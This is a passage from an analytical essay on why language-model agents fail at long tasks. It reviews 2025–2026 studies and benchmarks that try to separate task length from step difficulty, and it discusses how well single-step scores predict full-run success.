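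More recent tests also supply the whole procedure. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 open models a list of arithmetic steps and asked for the final value in one response. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. If every step were equally likely to be correct, 63% accuracy on 5 steps would imply almost 0% on 95. The observed average on 95 steps is higher because it combines results from different models and from operations of very different difficulty. Accuracy on addition and subtraction was about 35 percentage points higher than on multiplication and division.

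At 95 steps, 43% of the wrong results had no readable answer, so not all the failures were miscalculations. Panda and colleagues also varied how far back a step could look for earlier results. Accuracy fell by about 24 points when steps could use values from up to seven steps earlier instead of only the latest value. Two procedures with the same number of steps can therefore differ greatly in how much the model has to keep track of.

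In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested a much longer procedure over many turns. The open model gpt-oss-120b computed an MD5 hash, a 32-character fingerprint of a text, through 196 tool calls. The tools did all the arithmetic. The model only had to call them in the right order and pass four large numbers from one call to the next, swapping their positions after each round.

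With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a hash got it right. Another 71 runs produced no hash, because the model looped or stopped early, or because the researchers aborted the run during development. Counting those 71 as failures would lower the success rate from 62% to 20%. In the runs that reached a wrong hash, the most common new error was putting the four numbers in the wrong positions. Seven long runs skipped the same block of eight rounds, which would almost never happen if the slips were random and independent.

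Success also depended on keeping the model's reasoning from earlier turns. When the software deleted it, the model usually failed within 12 to 24 calls. This seems to conflict with the Qwen3 results, where thinking models did well with their earlier reasoning deleted. The difference may come from what each model was trained to handle. When Pai and Xian moved the same reasoning to another part of the conversation, gpt-oss-120b failed just as early, so missing information can't have been the whole problem.

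### Is keeping a sum a form of reasoning?

By Sinha and colleagues' definition, the running sum requires only execution, because the prompt supplies the plan. But working out that 57 − 64 − 32 is −39 takes a little reasoning, and a model that must answer immediately has to do it without writing down any steps. Qwen3-8B often broke the rules by including its working in the answer, as in "39 + 51 = 90", which the study counted as an error.

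The 15-turn result therefore measures something narrower than persistence. None of the seven models could reliably handle even two words in one turn with thinking switched off, but all of them could with written reasoning. If a little reasoning removes most of the errors, each step was probably too hard for a model to do almost perfectly without it. The experiment rules out planning as the cause of the failure, but it doesn't show that the number of steps alone was responsible.

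A running sum resembles some agent work, such as reconciling accounts or tracking stock, which involves carrying exact values through many updates. But an agent with a calculator or a spreadsheet wouldn't compute these values unaided, and many environments display the current state after every action. Sinha and colleagues call improvement on their task necessary but not sufficient for real long tasks, but I don't think it is necessary for an agent that can write a ten-line program to keep the sum.

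Real tasks also have features that the running sum lacks. They usually allow several correct plans, so an agent may depart from the one it received and still succeed. The agent has many possible actions and can often undo a mistake. However, the running sum's simplicity makes the planted-error test possible, because the researchers know the one correct total at every turn.

### Perfect help with one skill at a time

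Supplying the plan removes one possible cause of failure. Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, extended the idea to three, giving agents perfect help with one skill at a time and measuring how much more often they succeeded. They built three small environments in which a program always knows the best next action:

- In ListWorld, the agent removes items from a list until it matches a target, always working from left to right.
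- In TreeWorld, it searches a branching structure for a node with a given value, and sees a node's children only when it asks for them.
- In GridWorld, it moves across a grid to a goal and pays a penalty for stepping into holes.

In ListWorld, an agent can fail a simple task by using outdated positions. Suppose the list is 4, 7, 1, 9, 3 and the target is 4, 1, 3. Counting positions from 0, the agent removes the 7 at position 1, which moves the 9 from position 3 to position 2. If the agent still uses the old numbering, it removes the 3 instead of the 9 and can't put it back.

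The planning helper describes the next subtask, which is chosen so that completing it is always an optimal move. The state helper reports the current situation, such as the current contents of the list. History pruning deletes earlier turns and leaves only that report. Without the report, an agent with a pruned history would lose track of the situation, so pruning is used only with the state helper. This leaves six possible combinations of helpers rather than eight.

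Most of the tests used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which wrote out their reasoning but did not use thinking mode. Without help, they did well on short tasks and much worse on long ones. Even when their success rate was close to zero, more than 60% of their steps could be optimal. In ListWorld, one wrong removal ruins the run, so an agent that gets each step right 60% of the time would complete ten steps less than 1% of the time.

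Helpers improved success in most cases, but the most useful one depended on the environment. Pruning the history helped most in ListWorld, and the state report helped most in TreeWorld, where the agent has to keep track of which branches it hasn't explored. In GridWorld, the planning helper raised success, the state report made little difference, and pruning lowered success. Gemma 3 models gained little from planning help in ListWorld, presumably because choosing which item to remove wasn't what made them fail. This agrees with the running-sum result that a model can have the right plan and still fail to carry it out.

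A model that already succeeds 90% of the time can gain at most ten percentage points from help, so Rakhsha and colleagues gave larger models longer tasks. Without help, models of every size then succeeded about 30% of the time in ListWorld and TreeWorld and about 75% in GridWorld. Planning help raised success rates by about the same amount at every size. Larger models gained more from the state report, but this may be because their longer tasks gave them more to keep track of. Pruning the history helped the 4B and 8B models and hurt the 14B and 32B ones. Task length is a poor explanation for that difference, since longer tasks should have made pruning more helpful.

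Newer models can still do much better when told the current state. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one version of GPT-5.6 plan and another act in grid puzzles such as Sokoban. Supplying both with true facts about the board raised success from 47.2% to 84.1%. The agents normally worked from screenshots, so the facts may have corrected misread images as well as poor state tracking.

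A helper also adds text to the prompt, which could itself affect performance. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this in a task where limited memory had removed a result that a later step needed. With no help, four leading models got 11.3% of the affected steps right. Restoring the missing result raised this to 100%, while adding irrelevant text of the same length lowered it to 0%, so the improvement evidently came from the information itself.

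### Why the gains need not add up

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and at each step the agent must choose the right item and know where it is. It gets each of these right 95% of the time, independently, and can't repair a mistake.

| Help | Success | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | – |
| Perfect choice of item | 36% | 23 points |
| Perfect knowledge of position | 36% | 23 points |
| Both | 100% | 87 points |

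The separate gains add up to 46 points, barely half of the whole gap. Each helper leaves the other source of error in place, and over 20 steps that source alone still makes most runs fail. Someone who saw only the separate results might attribute the other half of the failures to something else.

The separate gains can also add up to more than the gain from using both kinds of help together. A planning hint such as "remove the item at position 2" includes both what to remove and where it is. If this hint and a state report each raise success from 40% to 80% by preventing the same errors, their separate gains add up to 80 points, but using both raises success by only 40 points.

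The gain also depends on the length of the task. If the agent above had only five steps, always choosing the right item would raise its success from 60% to 77%, a gain of 17 points instead of 23. At 100 steps, the same help would raise it from almost zero to less than 1%, so a test that used only the 100-step task would make choosing the right item look unimportant.

An agent given every helper may still score below 100%, because it can ignore a hint or misread a report. LUMINA's combinations of helpers show whether planning help improves performance more or less when the agent also knows the current state. They can't show how much pruning helps without the state report, because the design never separates the two.

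## Can one benchmark set length and difficulty independently?

A designer can combine length and difficulty in a factorial design, much as Rakhsha and colleagues combined their helpers, so that every length appears at every level of difficulty. Six lengths and nine levels of difficulty, for example, give 54 kinds of task. The designer can then measure how much extra length lowers performance at each level of difficulty. If the effect differs between levels, length and difficulty interact, and no single number describes the effect of length.

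### Percentage points or odds?

Suppose an agent attempts short and long tasks, some made of easy steps and others of hard ones.

| Steps | Short tasks | Long tasks | Fall in percentage points | Fall in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 93% | 5 | from 49 to 13.3 (a factor of 3.7) |
| Hard | 60% | 50% | 10 | from 1.5 to 1 (a factor of 1.5) |

Extra length lowers the success rate by twice as many percentage points when the steps are hard as when they are easy. But the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, shrink much more when the steps are easy. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, where multiplying the odds by a given factor always produces the same shift.

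Someone deciding whether to give an agent longer jobs should look at percentage points, because these count the extra failures. Someone who wants to know why long tasks fail needs a scale that matches the way length does its damage. If errors compound at a constant rate, success is S = pᵗ, and taking logarithms twice gives

ln(−ln S) = ln t + ln(−ln p).

The effects of length t and step accuracy p add up on this scale, but not on the log-odds scale. If every task doubles in length, a success rate of 90% falls to 81% and one of 50% falls to 25%. The odds of success are divided by 2.1 in the first case and by 3 in the second. An analyst using log-odds would therefore report that length lowers success more when steps are hard, even though each step is just as hard in the long tasks as in the short ones.

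Some interactions between length and difficulty appear on every scale, including percentage points and log-odds. One occurs when extra length lowers success on easy steps and raises it on hard ones. But if a model always fails or always succeeds, length shows no effect on any scale, so the design needs tasks that each model solves only some of the time.

### A timetable with gaps

Most agent benchmarks take whatever mix of length and difficulty their subject offers. *ACE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tau2-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated user. Telecom tasks took 59.6 steps on average and retail tasks took 26.6. Three models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini and a Claude model) scored about 74–79% on retail and 34–49% on telecom. Telecom tasks may be harder because they are longer or because they need more difficult diagnoses, and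 failed runs may have raised the step count. Length doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because all three models also scored lower on airline tasks than on retail tasks, even though airline tasks took slightly fewer steps (24.9).

In April 2026, Yang and colleagues introduced a benchmark, later called AgentCE-Bench, to set length and difficulty separately. The agent receives a partly filled grid, such as a course timetable with five days and seven periods, and has to fill the hidden slots. The number of hidden slots sets the length. Each slot has a list of candidates, only one of which is right. Some wrong candidates break a rule for that slot. Others, called decoys, obey the slot's rules but break a rule that applies to the whole grid. The number of decoys sets the difficulty.

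In one example, the second period of the first day needs a course with a difficulty of at most 4 and a price of at most 460. The right answer is Analysis 191, with a difficulty of 1 and a price of 379. Of the 24 wrong candidates, 17 break the slot's rules, so the agent can eliminate them by filtering the list. The other seven are decoys that satisfy those rules. The global rules include a minimum of 85 credits and a maximum total price of 10,895. Suppose the correct timetable costs 10,850. A decoy priced at 450 is within the slot's limit, but choosing it instead of Analysis 191 would raise the total to 10,921, which is over the maximum. To reject it, the agent has to consider the prices of the other 34 courses, including those it hasn't chosen yet.

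The agent can ask which of a slot's candidates meet a condition, such as a price of at most 460, but it can't read all their details at once. Two other tools check the slot's rules and the global rules and return only yes or no.

To validate the settings, Yang and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. With no decoys, steps rose roughly in proportion to the number of slots, which ranged from 1 to 21. With 15 slots, scores fell as the number of decoys rose from 0 to 25. On the full benchmark of 324 tasks, the three models scored 36.1%, 46.0% and 74.7%. The best of the 13 open models tested, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, scored 84.9%.

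The benchmark covers six subjects, including meal plans, travel and computer parts. Qwen3.5-27B's scores ranged from 68.5% to 79.6% across the subjects. The highest and lowest scores differ by six tasks out of 54, which could easily be due to chance, so the subject seems to matter little.

### Do more slots also make the reasoning harder?

Yang and colleagues call the two settings orthogonal, meaning that a designer can change one without affecting the other. Their validation shows that adding slots lengthens a run and adding decoys lowers the score. Orthogonality also requires that extra slots not change how hard each decision is and that extra decoys not change the run's length. Extra decoys probably do lengthen the run, because they give the agent more combinations to check.

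The first condition is plausible when there are no decoys. Only one candidate then obeys each slot's rules, so the agent can fill each slot independently, and adding slots mostly repeats the same work. Decoys make the slots depend on one another through the global rules.

The number of decoys is a total for the whole grid, so the size of the search also depends on how many slots contain them. If all 15 decoys are in one slot, 16 candidates obey that slot's rules, and the agent has 16 possible timetables to compare. The timetable in the example spreads its 15 decoys over four slots, in groups of seven, five, two and one, which gives 8 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 288 possible timetables. With one decoy in each of 15 slots, there would be 2¹⁵ = 32,768. The difficulty setting is 15 in all three cases. An agent can avoid trying every combination by keeping track of the totals, but that is the harder reasoning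 that the number of decoys is meant to control.

Extra slots also delay evidence of a mistake. The task generator gives priority to decoys that break no upper limit while later slots are still empty, so an agent that has chosen too expensive a course may see nothing wrong with the total until it has filled more of the grid. With only one gap, the total is complete as soon as the agent fills it.

The benchmark has too few tasks to show how strongly the settings interact. It has one task per combination in each subject, or six per combination overall. An interaction compares the effect of length at two levels of difficulty, which takes four combinations. With six tasks in each and success rates near 50%, the standard error of that comparison is about 41 percentage points. Merging the combinations into four groups of about 81 tasks would still leave a 95% margin of error of about 22 points for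 a single model.

The design also includes one combination that is impossible as Yang and colleagues describe it, a timetable with one hidden slot and 25 decoys. They give each slot 25 candidates, including the right one, so a single slot can have at most 24 decoys.

A designer could remove the dependence between slots by using 15 timetables with one gap each, all with the same number of decoys, instead of one timetable with 15 gaps. Changing the length would then affect difficulty much less. But the agent would be doing 15 unrelated jobs, so its early actions would have no effect on later ones.

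### Joining solved problems into a chain

Chained problems make later work depend on earlier work while keeping the difficulty of each part nearly constant. *R-HORIZON* (2025) takes existing mathematics problems with whole-number answers and replaces a number in each later problem with a formula that produces the same number from the previous answer. In one chain, the first answer is 809, and the second problem describes a walk whose duration in hours is that answer minus 805, which gives the original 4. A model that has solved the first problem therefore faces the same second problem as it would alone. A chain counts as solved only if every answer is right.

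*h1* does something similar with the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K, using the answer to each problem in the next. In one example, Weng babysits for 50 minutes at $12 an hour and earns $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount and needs another $5 to buy it. James then writes letters with as many pages as Betty needs dollars, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year.

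The table compares accuracy on whole chains with the accuracy expected if errors were independent, calculated by multiplying average accuracies on single problems. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong school students, and MATH500 is an easier set of competition problems.

| Model | Problems | Accuracy on one | Chain length | Product | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 5 | 72% | 69.2% |
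| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 5 | 67% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 5 | 51% | 24.6% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 93.6% | 8 | 59% | 11.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | GSM8K | 82.8% | 2 | 69% | 35.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | GSM8K | 82.8% | 3 | 57% | 20.1% |

The two results for Qwen3-235B-Thinking are the most informative. The model was almost equally accurate on single problems from 2024 and 2025, and the chains were equally long, but its accuracy fell far short of the product of its single-problem accuracies only on the 2025 chains. So single-problem accuracy and chain length together don't determine how much accuracy a model loses. The 2025 problems may need longer solutions, leaving the model more text to manage. The model may also have seen more of the 2024 problems in training.

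*R-HORIZON* raises the possibility of such contamination because models sometimes got the last answer right after an earlier mistake, which should have given them the wrong number to work with. One of its examples suggests a more innocent explanation. The last problem in a chain concerns a 13th root of unity that is not equal to a certain number, which the model is supposed to calculate from the previous answer. Anyone familiar with such problems would guess that the number is 1, so the last problem can be solved without the others.

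In a control with R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500, accuracy was already below the product when the problems appeared together in one prompt without any links, and linking them lowered it much further. Most errors were mistakes within individual problems, and few came from calculating the links. Models also often stopped before reaching the last problem. They tended to spend more of their reasoning on the early problems, which suggests that some of the shortfall comes from poor budgeting.

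### Is there a separate skill for long chains?

*h1* argues that accuracy on single problems isn't enough, because long chains need skills that single problems don't exercise, such as keeping track of intermediate values. It writes the probability that everything is correct up to problem j as

sⱼ = p × σⱼ × sⱼ₋₁,

where p is the accuracy on a single problem and σⱼ is the reliability of the additional skills needed at position j. If σⱼ were always 1, this would reduce to the product of single-problem accuracies.

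The strongest evidence comes from training Qwen-2.5-3B in two ways with equal amounts of computation. One version trained only on single problems, and the other on chains that gradually grew from one problem to five. Their accuracy on single problems was almost the same, at 86.8% and 86.0%, so a difference in p can't explain why the first scored 37.1% on chains of two and the second scored 58.5%.

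*R-HORIZON* found a similar result with R1-Qwen-7B. Training on single problems raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 48.3% to 57.9%, but raised its accuracy on pairs only from 16.4% to 16.7%. Training on pairs raised the two scores to 65.4% and 34.1%.

It's less clear that the extra skill has much to do with length. Qwen-2.5-3B's original scores imply σ values of about 0.51, 0.69, 0.40 and 0.64 for the second to fifth problems. These values don't decline steadily, and the first link alone halves the success rate. A model that was simply bad at reading references to earlier answers could produce similar results. In that case, training on chains would help by making the format familiar, although *h1* also reports gains on other tasks, including logic puzzles.

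These chains are also limited as evidence about agents because the model receives all the problems at once and answers them in one response, except in a set of web-search tasks in *R-HORIZON*. The results therefore concern the length of the reasoning more than the number of turns.

### Deeper proofs in richer logics

Chains keep the difficulty of each link constant, but a factorial design also has to vary it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, vary it with ScaleLogic, a program that generates logic problems. A model receives facts and rules about people with made-up properties, along with four possible conclusions, and must pick the one that follows. The program builds a proof for each conclusion, then breaks three of the proofs by removing a fact or rule or reversing part of one.

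The depth of the proof, the number of deductions on its longest path, sets the length, while the richness of the logic sets the difficulty. The simplest problems have only "if-then" rules, and four further levels add "and", "not", "or" and finally rules that apply to everyone.

Wang and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, each on one logic with proofs up to a given depth. They counted the training steps each copy needed to reach 90% accuracy on new problems of the same kind.

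| Logic | Steps for depths up to 8 | Steps for depths up to 14 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If-then" and "and" | 14 | 32 | 2.3 times |
| With "not" | 17 | 42 | 2.5 times |
| With "or" as well | 40 | 145 | 3.6 times |
| With rules about everyone as well | 98 | 414 | 4.2 times |

Increasing depth adds more training steps in richer logics, both in absolute number and proportionally. Training steps T and depth D closely follow the formula T = aDᵞ, where a is a constant. The exponent γ rises from 1.05 for plain "if-then" rules to 2.60 for the richest logic. Doubling the depth therefore roughly doubles the training needed in the simplest logic and multiplies it by six in the richest.

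This may not be an interaction between length and difficulty, because proofs of the same depth aren't necessarily equally long in every logic. When a rule contains "and", the model has to establish two things before it can apply the rule, so a proof can branch and require more deductions without getting deeper. At depth 16, the average prompt was 725 tokens with plain rules and 1,055 with "and".

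Several checks by Wang and colleagues count against text length as the explanation. Problems with plain rules up to depth 96 had prompts of about 3,000 tokens and took 80 training steps, while problems in the richest logic up to depth 8 had prompts of 744 tokens and took 98 steps. The researchers also padded the plain rules with empty phrases such as "and True", which made the prompts longer and the wording more complicated but left γ almost unchanged. However, these checks don't equalise the number of deductions. A stricter design would generate proofs matched in both depth and number of deductions.

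The size of the interaction depends on the training method as well as the kind of problem. In the logic with "and", the exponent γ was 1.70 when training mixed all depths from the start, 1.33 when the depth increased gradually, and 2.36 when training used only the deepest problems.

Like the Sudoku experiments, these results mainly concern training. The closest they come to measuring a finished model is a test in the richest logic at depths not used in training. Copies of the model trained on depths up to 12 and 14 did no better than guessing at roughly three times those depths.

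### Breaking real software in measured ways

Designers can't set length and difficulty as freely in realistic tasks, but they can measure them. Hariharan, Girit and colleagues (2025) made the 930 repair tasks in *Breakpoint* by damaging 30 software projects whose tests all passed. In some tasks, they deleted the contents of one function, a named block of code that does a particular job, and told the agent which one. In others, a language model planted subtle bugs that the agent first had to find.

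They used two measures of difficulty for the deleted functions. The number of lines of code stands for local difficulty. Harmonic centrality stands for how closely the rest of the program depends on the function:

H(f) = the sum of 1 / distance(g, f) over every other function g that leads to f.

The distance is the number of calls it takes to get from g to f. If three functions call f directly and two others reach it in two calls, f has a centrality of 3 × 1 + 2 × ½ = 4.

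A logistic regression estimated the effect of each measure while holding the other constant. A function one standard deviation longer had about 55% lower odds of a successful repair, and one that was one standard deviation more central had about 20% lower odds. If a function had a 50% chance of repair, these differences would reduce it to 31% and 44%, respectively. A 90% chance would fall to 80% and 88%.

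The regression doesn't show that the two kinds of difficulty are independent. Hariharan and colleagues report no term for the combination of length and centrality, so their model assumes that the two effects add in log-odds. Long functions also tend to be central. On a measure of fit where 1 means perfect prediction, lines of code alone scored 0.216, centrality alone 0.183, and both together 0.221. Centrality adds very little once length is known, so its separate effect is hard to estimate. A factorial design avoids this problem by including equal numbers of long and short functions at each level of centrality, though some of those combinations may be rare in real software.

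Comparing what improved performance gives better evidence that the two measures capture different things. The functions that o4-mini, a reasoning model, repaired were longer than those GPT-4o repaired, but not detectably more central. When o4-mini could make 32 tool calls and submit eight attempts, instead of eight calls and two attempts, the functions it repaired were noticeably more central and only slightly longer. These results suggest that stronger reasoning helps with complicated code and more interaction helps with code that has many connections. The evidence is not conclusive, because the two models differ in more than reasoning and the larger budget increased both exploration and testing.

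Neither measure clearly predicted success when the agent had to find a planted bug. When agents identified a damaged function, they succeeded 59% to 92% of the time, depending on the model, so finding it was a large part of the problem.

Hariharan and colleagues also varied the number of bugs planted at once, which is the closest of their settings to task length. With four bugs in related functions, o4-mini repaired none of the programs. But it had the same budget as for one bug, 32 tool calls and eight attempts, so it had only a quarter as much of each per bug. A correct repair may also leave a test failing because of another bug, and the agent may then conclude that the repair was wrong. To measure the effect of length more cleanly, a designer could increase the budget with the number of bugs and plant the bugs in unrelated parts of the program, each with its own tests.

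## Do scores from short tests predict success on long tasks?

Running agents through hundreds of long tasks is slow and expensive, so researchers often test single decisions instead. They take a recording of a successful run, usually by an expert or a solving program, and stop it at each state. The model receives that state, outputs its next action, and scores a point if the action matches the recorded one. The test then moves to the next recorded state, whatever the model answered.

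Testing models at recorded states is quick, and every model gets the same decisions. But the model never has to deal with situations that its own mistakes would create. Any history included in the test is also free of errors, and in the running-sum experiment, planted errors made models less accurate. Accuracy at recorded states can therefore overestimate success on full runs.

Predictions from short tests can also be too pessimistic. An agent that notices its mistakes and tries again can finish a task despite many wrong choices. The recorded action is also not always the only good one. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* found 65 answers that differed from the recording but were legal and moved the task forward, in tasks whose steps could be done in more than one order.

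### The same model, step by step and alone

That study, from October 2026, measured both step accuracy and full runs. Its tasks are chains of 4, 8 or 16 operations on small tables, such as sorting or filtering rows. At each step the agent sees the tables made so far and two candidate operations, only one of which is useful at that point. The agent may make up to twice as many calls as the task needs. The software rejects wrong calls and leaves the tables unchanged.

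The table compares the results of Qwen3-1.7B, before any training on these tasks, with two predictions. The first, pᵗ, assumes that one mistake ends the run. The second assumes that the agent can retry within its budget and that every attempt has the same independent chance of being right.

| Steps | Right choice after a correct history | Predicted by pᵗ | Predicted with retries | Tasks completed alone |
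|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42.5% | 3% | 46% | 10% (2 of 20) |
| 8 | 36.9% | 0.03% | 20% | 0% |
| 16 | 35.9% | almost 0% | 7% | 0% |

The results fit pᵗ to within chance, even though pᵗ assumes no recovery from a failed step and this agent was allowed to retry. If its retries had been independent, it would have finished about nine of the 20 four-step tasks and four of the eight-step ones. It finished two and none, respectively, so the results fit pᵗ because the retries helped very little.

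The step scores suggest why. The model scored below the 50% expected from choosing between the two operations at random. It wrote the call correctly 167 times out of 168 when told which operation to use, so it apparently favored the wrong operation in some systematic way. It also always gave its most probable answer, which makes it likely to repeat a rejected choice.

The larger Qwen3.8-27B, also untrained on these tasks, completed 16 of the 20 sixteen-step tasks when working alone, although it did not choose correctly at every recorded state on any of them. It had at least one call rejected in every run and needed 22.8 calls on average. Its accuracy after the fourth step was 82%. If it was that accurate throughout, pᵗ predicts 4% success and assuming independent retries predicts nearly 100%, compared with the actual 80%.

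The same formula fits the small model but underestimates the large one's task completion twentyfold. To predict completion, a tester also needs to know what the agent does after a mistake and how the mistake affects the rest of the task. A wrong call was harmless here, but if it had damaged a table, Qwen3.8-27B would probably have finished far fewer tasks.

### A short test has to look like the long task

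Qwen3-1.7B completed no sixteen-step workflows after training on four-step ones. When the researchers showed it the contents of only the tables needed for the next correct operation, the same model completed 18 of 20 sixteen-step tasks, and its accuracy after the fourth step rose from 50.4% to 98.3%. This suggests that the number of steps did not cause the earlier failures.

The shortened display also hints at which tables matter, but this explains only part of the gain. When both versions included an explicit hint, the model completed 7 of 20 tasks with every table shown and 19 of 20 with the shortened display. Prompt length alone also had little effect on eight-step tasks, where adding eight irrelevant tables more than quadrupled the length but reduced completions only from 8 to 7 out of 20.

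Models can learn to depend on the display used in training. Qwen3-1.7B was trained three times on sixteen-step workflows with the shortened display. Each resulting model completed all 50 test tasks with that display but none when it saw every table. These models would have scored nearly perfectly on a short test that used the shortened display.

Recovery from an error also depended on the display. The researchers inserted the same rejected call after four correct steps in runs by two trained versions of Qwen3-8B. The version trained with every table visible still finished all 50 tasks when it could see every table. The version trained with the shortened display finished 49 with that display but none with every table visible, where it kept making rejected calls until its budget ran out.

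One model can have a higher step score than another but a lower completion rate. On ScienceWorld, the text simulation of laboratory procedures, the study trained one version of Qwen3.8-27B on short procedures only and another on a mixture of lengths, then tested both on the same 30 tasks. Each figure combines three training runs.

| Training | Agreement with recorded actions | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
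| Short procedures | 69.8% | 46 of 90 |
| Mixed lengths | 81.6% | 27 of 90 |

Part of the reason may be that the two scores weight procedures differently. An 80-step procedure counts ten times as much as an eight-step one in the step score, but they count equally in the completion score. A model could therefore raise its step score by improving on long procedures without ever finishing them. The simulator also rejected more of the mixed-length version's commands as unreadable.

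### Do the rankings at least agree?

A short test that can't predict the completion rate might still identify the better model. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check. The benchmark compares ordinary language models with models that choose among listed options without writing any text. One part tests the models on 3,481 recorded agent steps, with questions such as which action to take or whether the task is complete. Another part runs them in simulated environments that include web shopping, coding, games and driving. The comparison uses 127 of these environments.

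| Model | Accuracy on single steps | Single-step questions unanswered | Success in full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 71.3% | 0.3% | 32.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.1% | 0.1% | 22.9% |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | 67.8% | 13.7% | 26.5% |
| Jev | 67.8% | 13.2% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.8% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 65.8% | 0.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8% | 10.2% | 6.6% |

Ranking the 19 models by step accuracy gives broadly the same order as ranking them by success in full runs. The correlation between the ranks is about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical order. Much of that correlation comes from very weak models, which do badly on both measures. Among the nine models with the best step accuracy, the correlation is about 0.5, which could easily be chance with so few models. Their step scores lie within four points of one another, but their success in full runs ranges from 5.7%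 to 32.9%.

Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate in full runs, but some of the disagreement between single-step scores and full-run results arises because unanswered questions count as wrong. Vega and Jev left more than 13% of the single-step questions unanswered but almost none of the decisions in full runs. They were right roughly 78% of the time on the questions they answered, so their single-step scores understate their ability. Unanswered questions can't explain the result for Qwen3.5-9B, which answered everything and still did badly in full runs.

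The two parts also use different tasks. In some environments, including the driving ones, the world keeps moving while the model decides, so a slow model can lose despite choosing well. The comparison therefore shows that a step score is a poor way to choose between similar models, but not how much of the change in ranking comes from length. A cleaner comparison would record states from the same environments as the full runs.

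gpt-oss-20b ranked twelfth on single steps but fourth in full runs, and it was the only model in this comparison that reasoned before answering. Reasoning may help more in a run that has gone off course than at a state where everything has gone right so far, but a result from one model isn't enough to establish that.

### Lengthening realistic tasks

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) started with short, realistic tasks and lengthened them, rather than testing isolated steps. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, which newer models have since replaced.

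Goal distance measures a task's length as the fewest actions an ideal agent would need to complete it. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions.

HORIZON lengthens tasks in two ways. Depth extension adds steps that the agent cannot skip, such as permission checks in an operating system or filters in a database query. Breadth extension joins several independent tasks into one. For example, a robot might have to stack some cubes and then line up a sphere without knocking the stack over.

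Outside the robot tasks, success held steady or declined slowly over the first few extensions, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few extensions on websites and later in operating systems and databases. In these settings, the gap between models also narrowed once success was low, so a clear lead on short tasks was of little use for predicting which model would lead on long ones. On the robot tasks, success fell steeply almost from the start.

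If accuracy per action were constant and each extension added the same number of actions, the success rate would fall most at the first extension. For example, if each extension kept 90% of the successes, the rate would go from 100% to 90%, 81% and 73%. A rate that holds steady and then drops sharply means that either the added steps were harder, the agents got worse as they went, or the later extensions added more actions than the earlier ones.

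We can't tell which from this design, because it doesn't hold reasoning fixed. HORIZON's measure of depth counts nested subgoals and conditional branches, so a deeper task may require the agent to choose between two plans and then merge the results. An extra database filter adds both an action and a condition to get right. Breadth extension comes closer to changing length alone, since each part could be a separate task, but the agent still has to keep track of several goals and check that one job hasn't interfered with another.

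Wang, Bai and colleagues argue that the comparison is controlled because each level contains all the tasks from the level below plus some longer ones. But any fall in the success rate then comes from the added tasks. Suppose one level has 20 tasks and a success rate of 80%, and the next adds 20 more tasks and has a success rate of 60%. The added tasks must have a success rate of 40%, and the nesting doesn't show whether that is because they are longer, harder or both.

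To find the causes of failure, the researchers used a language model to sort failed runs into seven overlapping categories. They report that planning errors and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. In one example, an agent filters a shop for new products but, after a long search, puts a "renewed" one in the basket, even though the instruction to buy a new one is still in its context. In another, an agent leaves deleted records in an early database table, so every later analysis includes them.

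The shift is plausible, but it partly follows from the definitions. An agent can't forget an early instruction in a two-step task, or build ten results on a bad table if the task needs only one result. The main chart of causes also separates runs by domain rather than by length, so it doesn't show the shift directly. On 40 failed runs, the judge agreed with one human annotator more closely than two humans agreed with each other (0.84 against 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). That may mean the judge learned one person's way of classifying failures.

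### Measuring length in human hours

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of the agents' success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks in the set that take a skilled person two hours.

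Those two hours measure how long a human expert takes, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. METR describes the human time as a measure of a task's difficulty. But an expert might spend two hours on two hundred routine edits or on one difficult bug, and both would count as two-hour tasks.

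METR's choice of tasks further mixes difficulty with length. It counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only in light of earlier ones. This choice is reasonable for measuring useful work, but it excludes tasks that get longer without getting harder.

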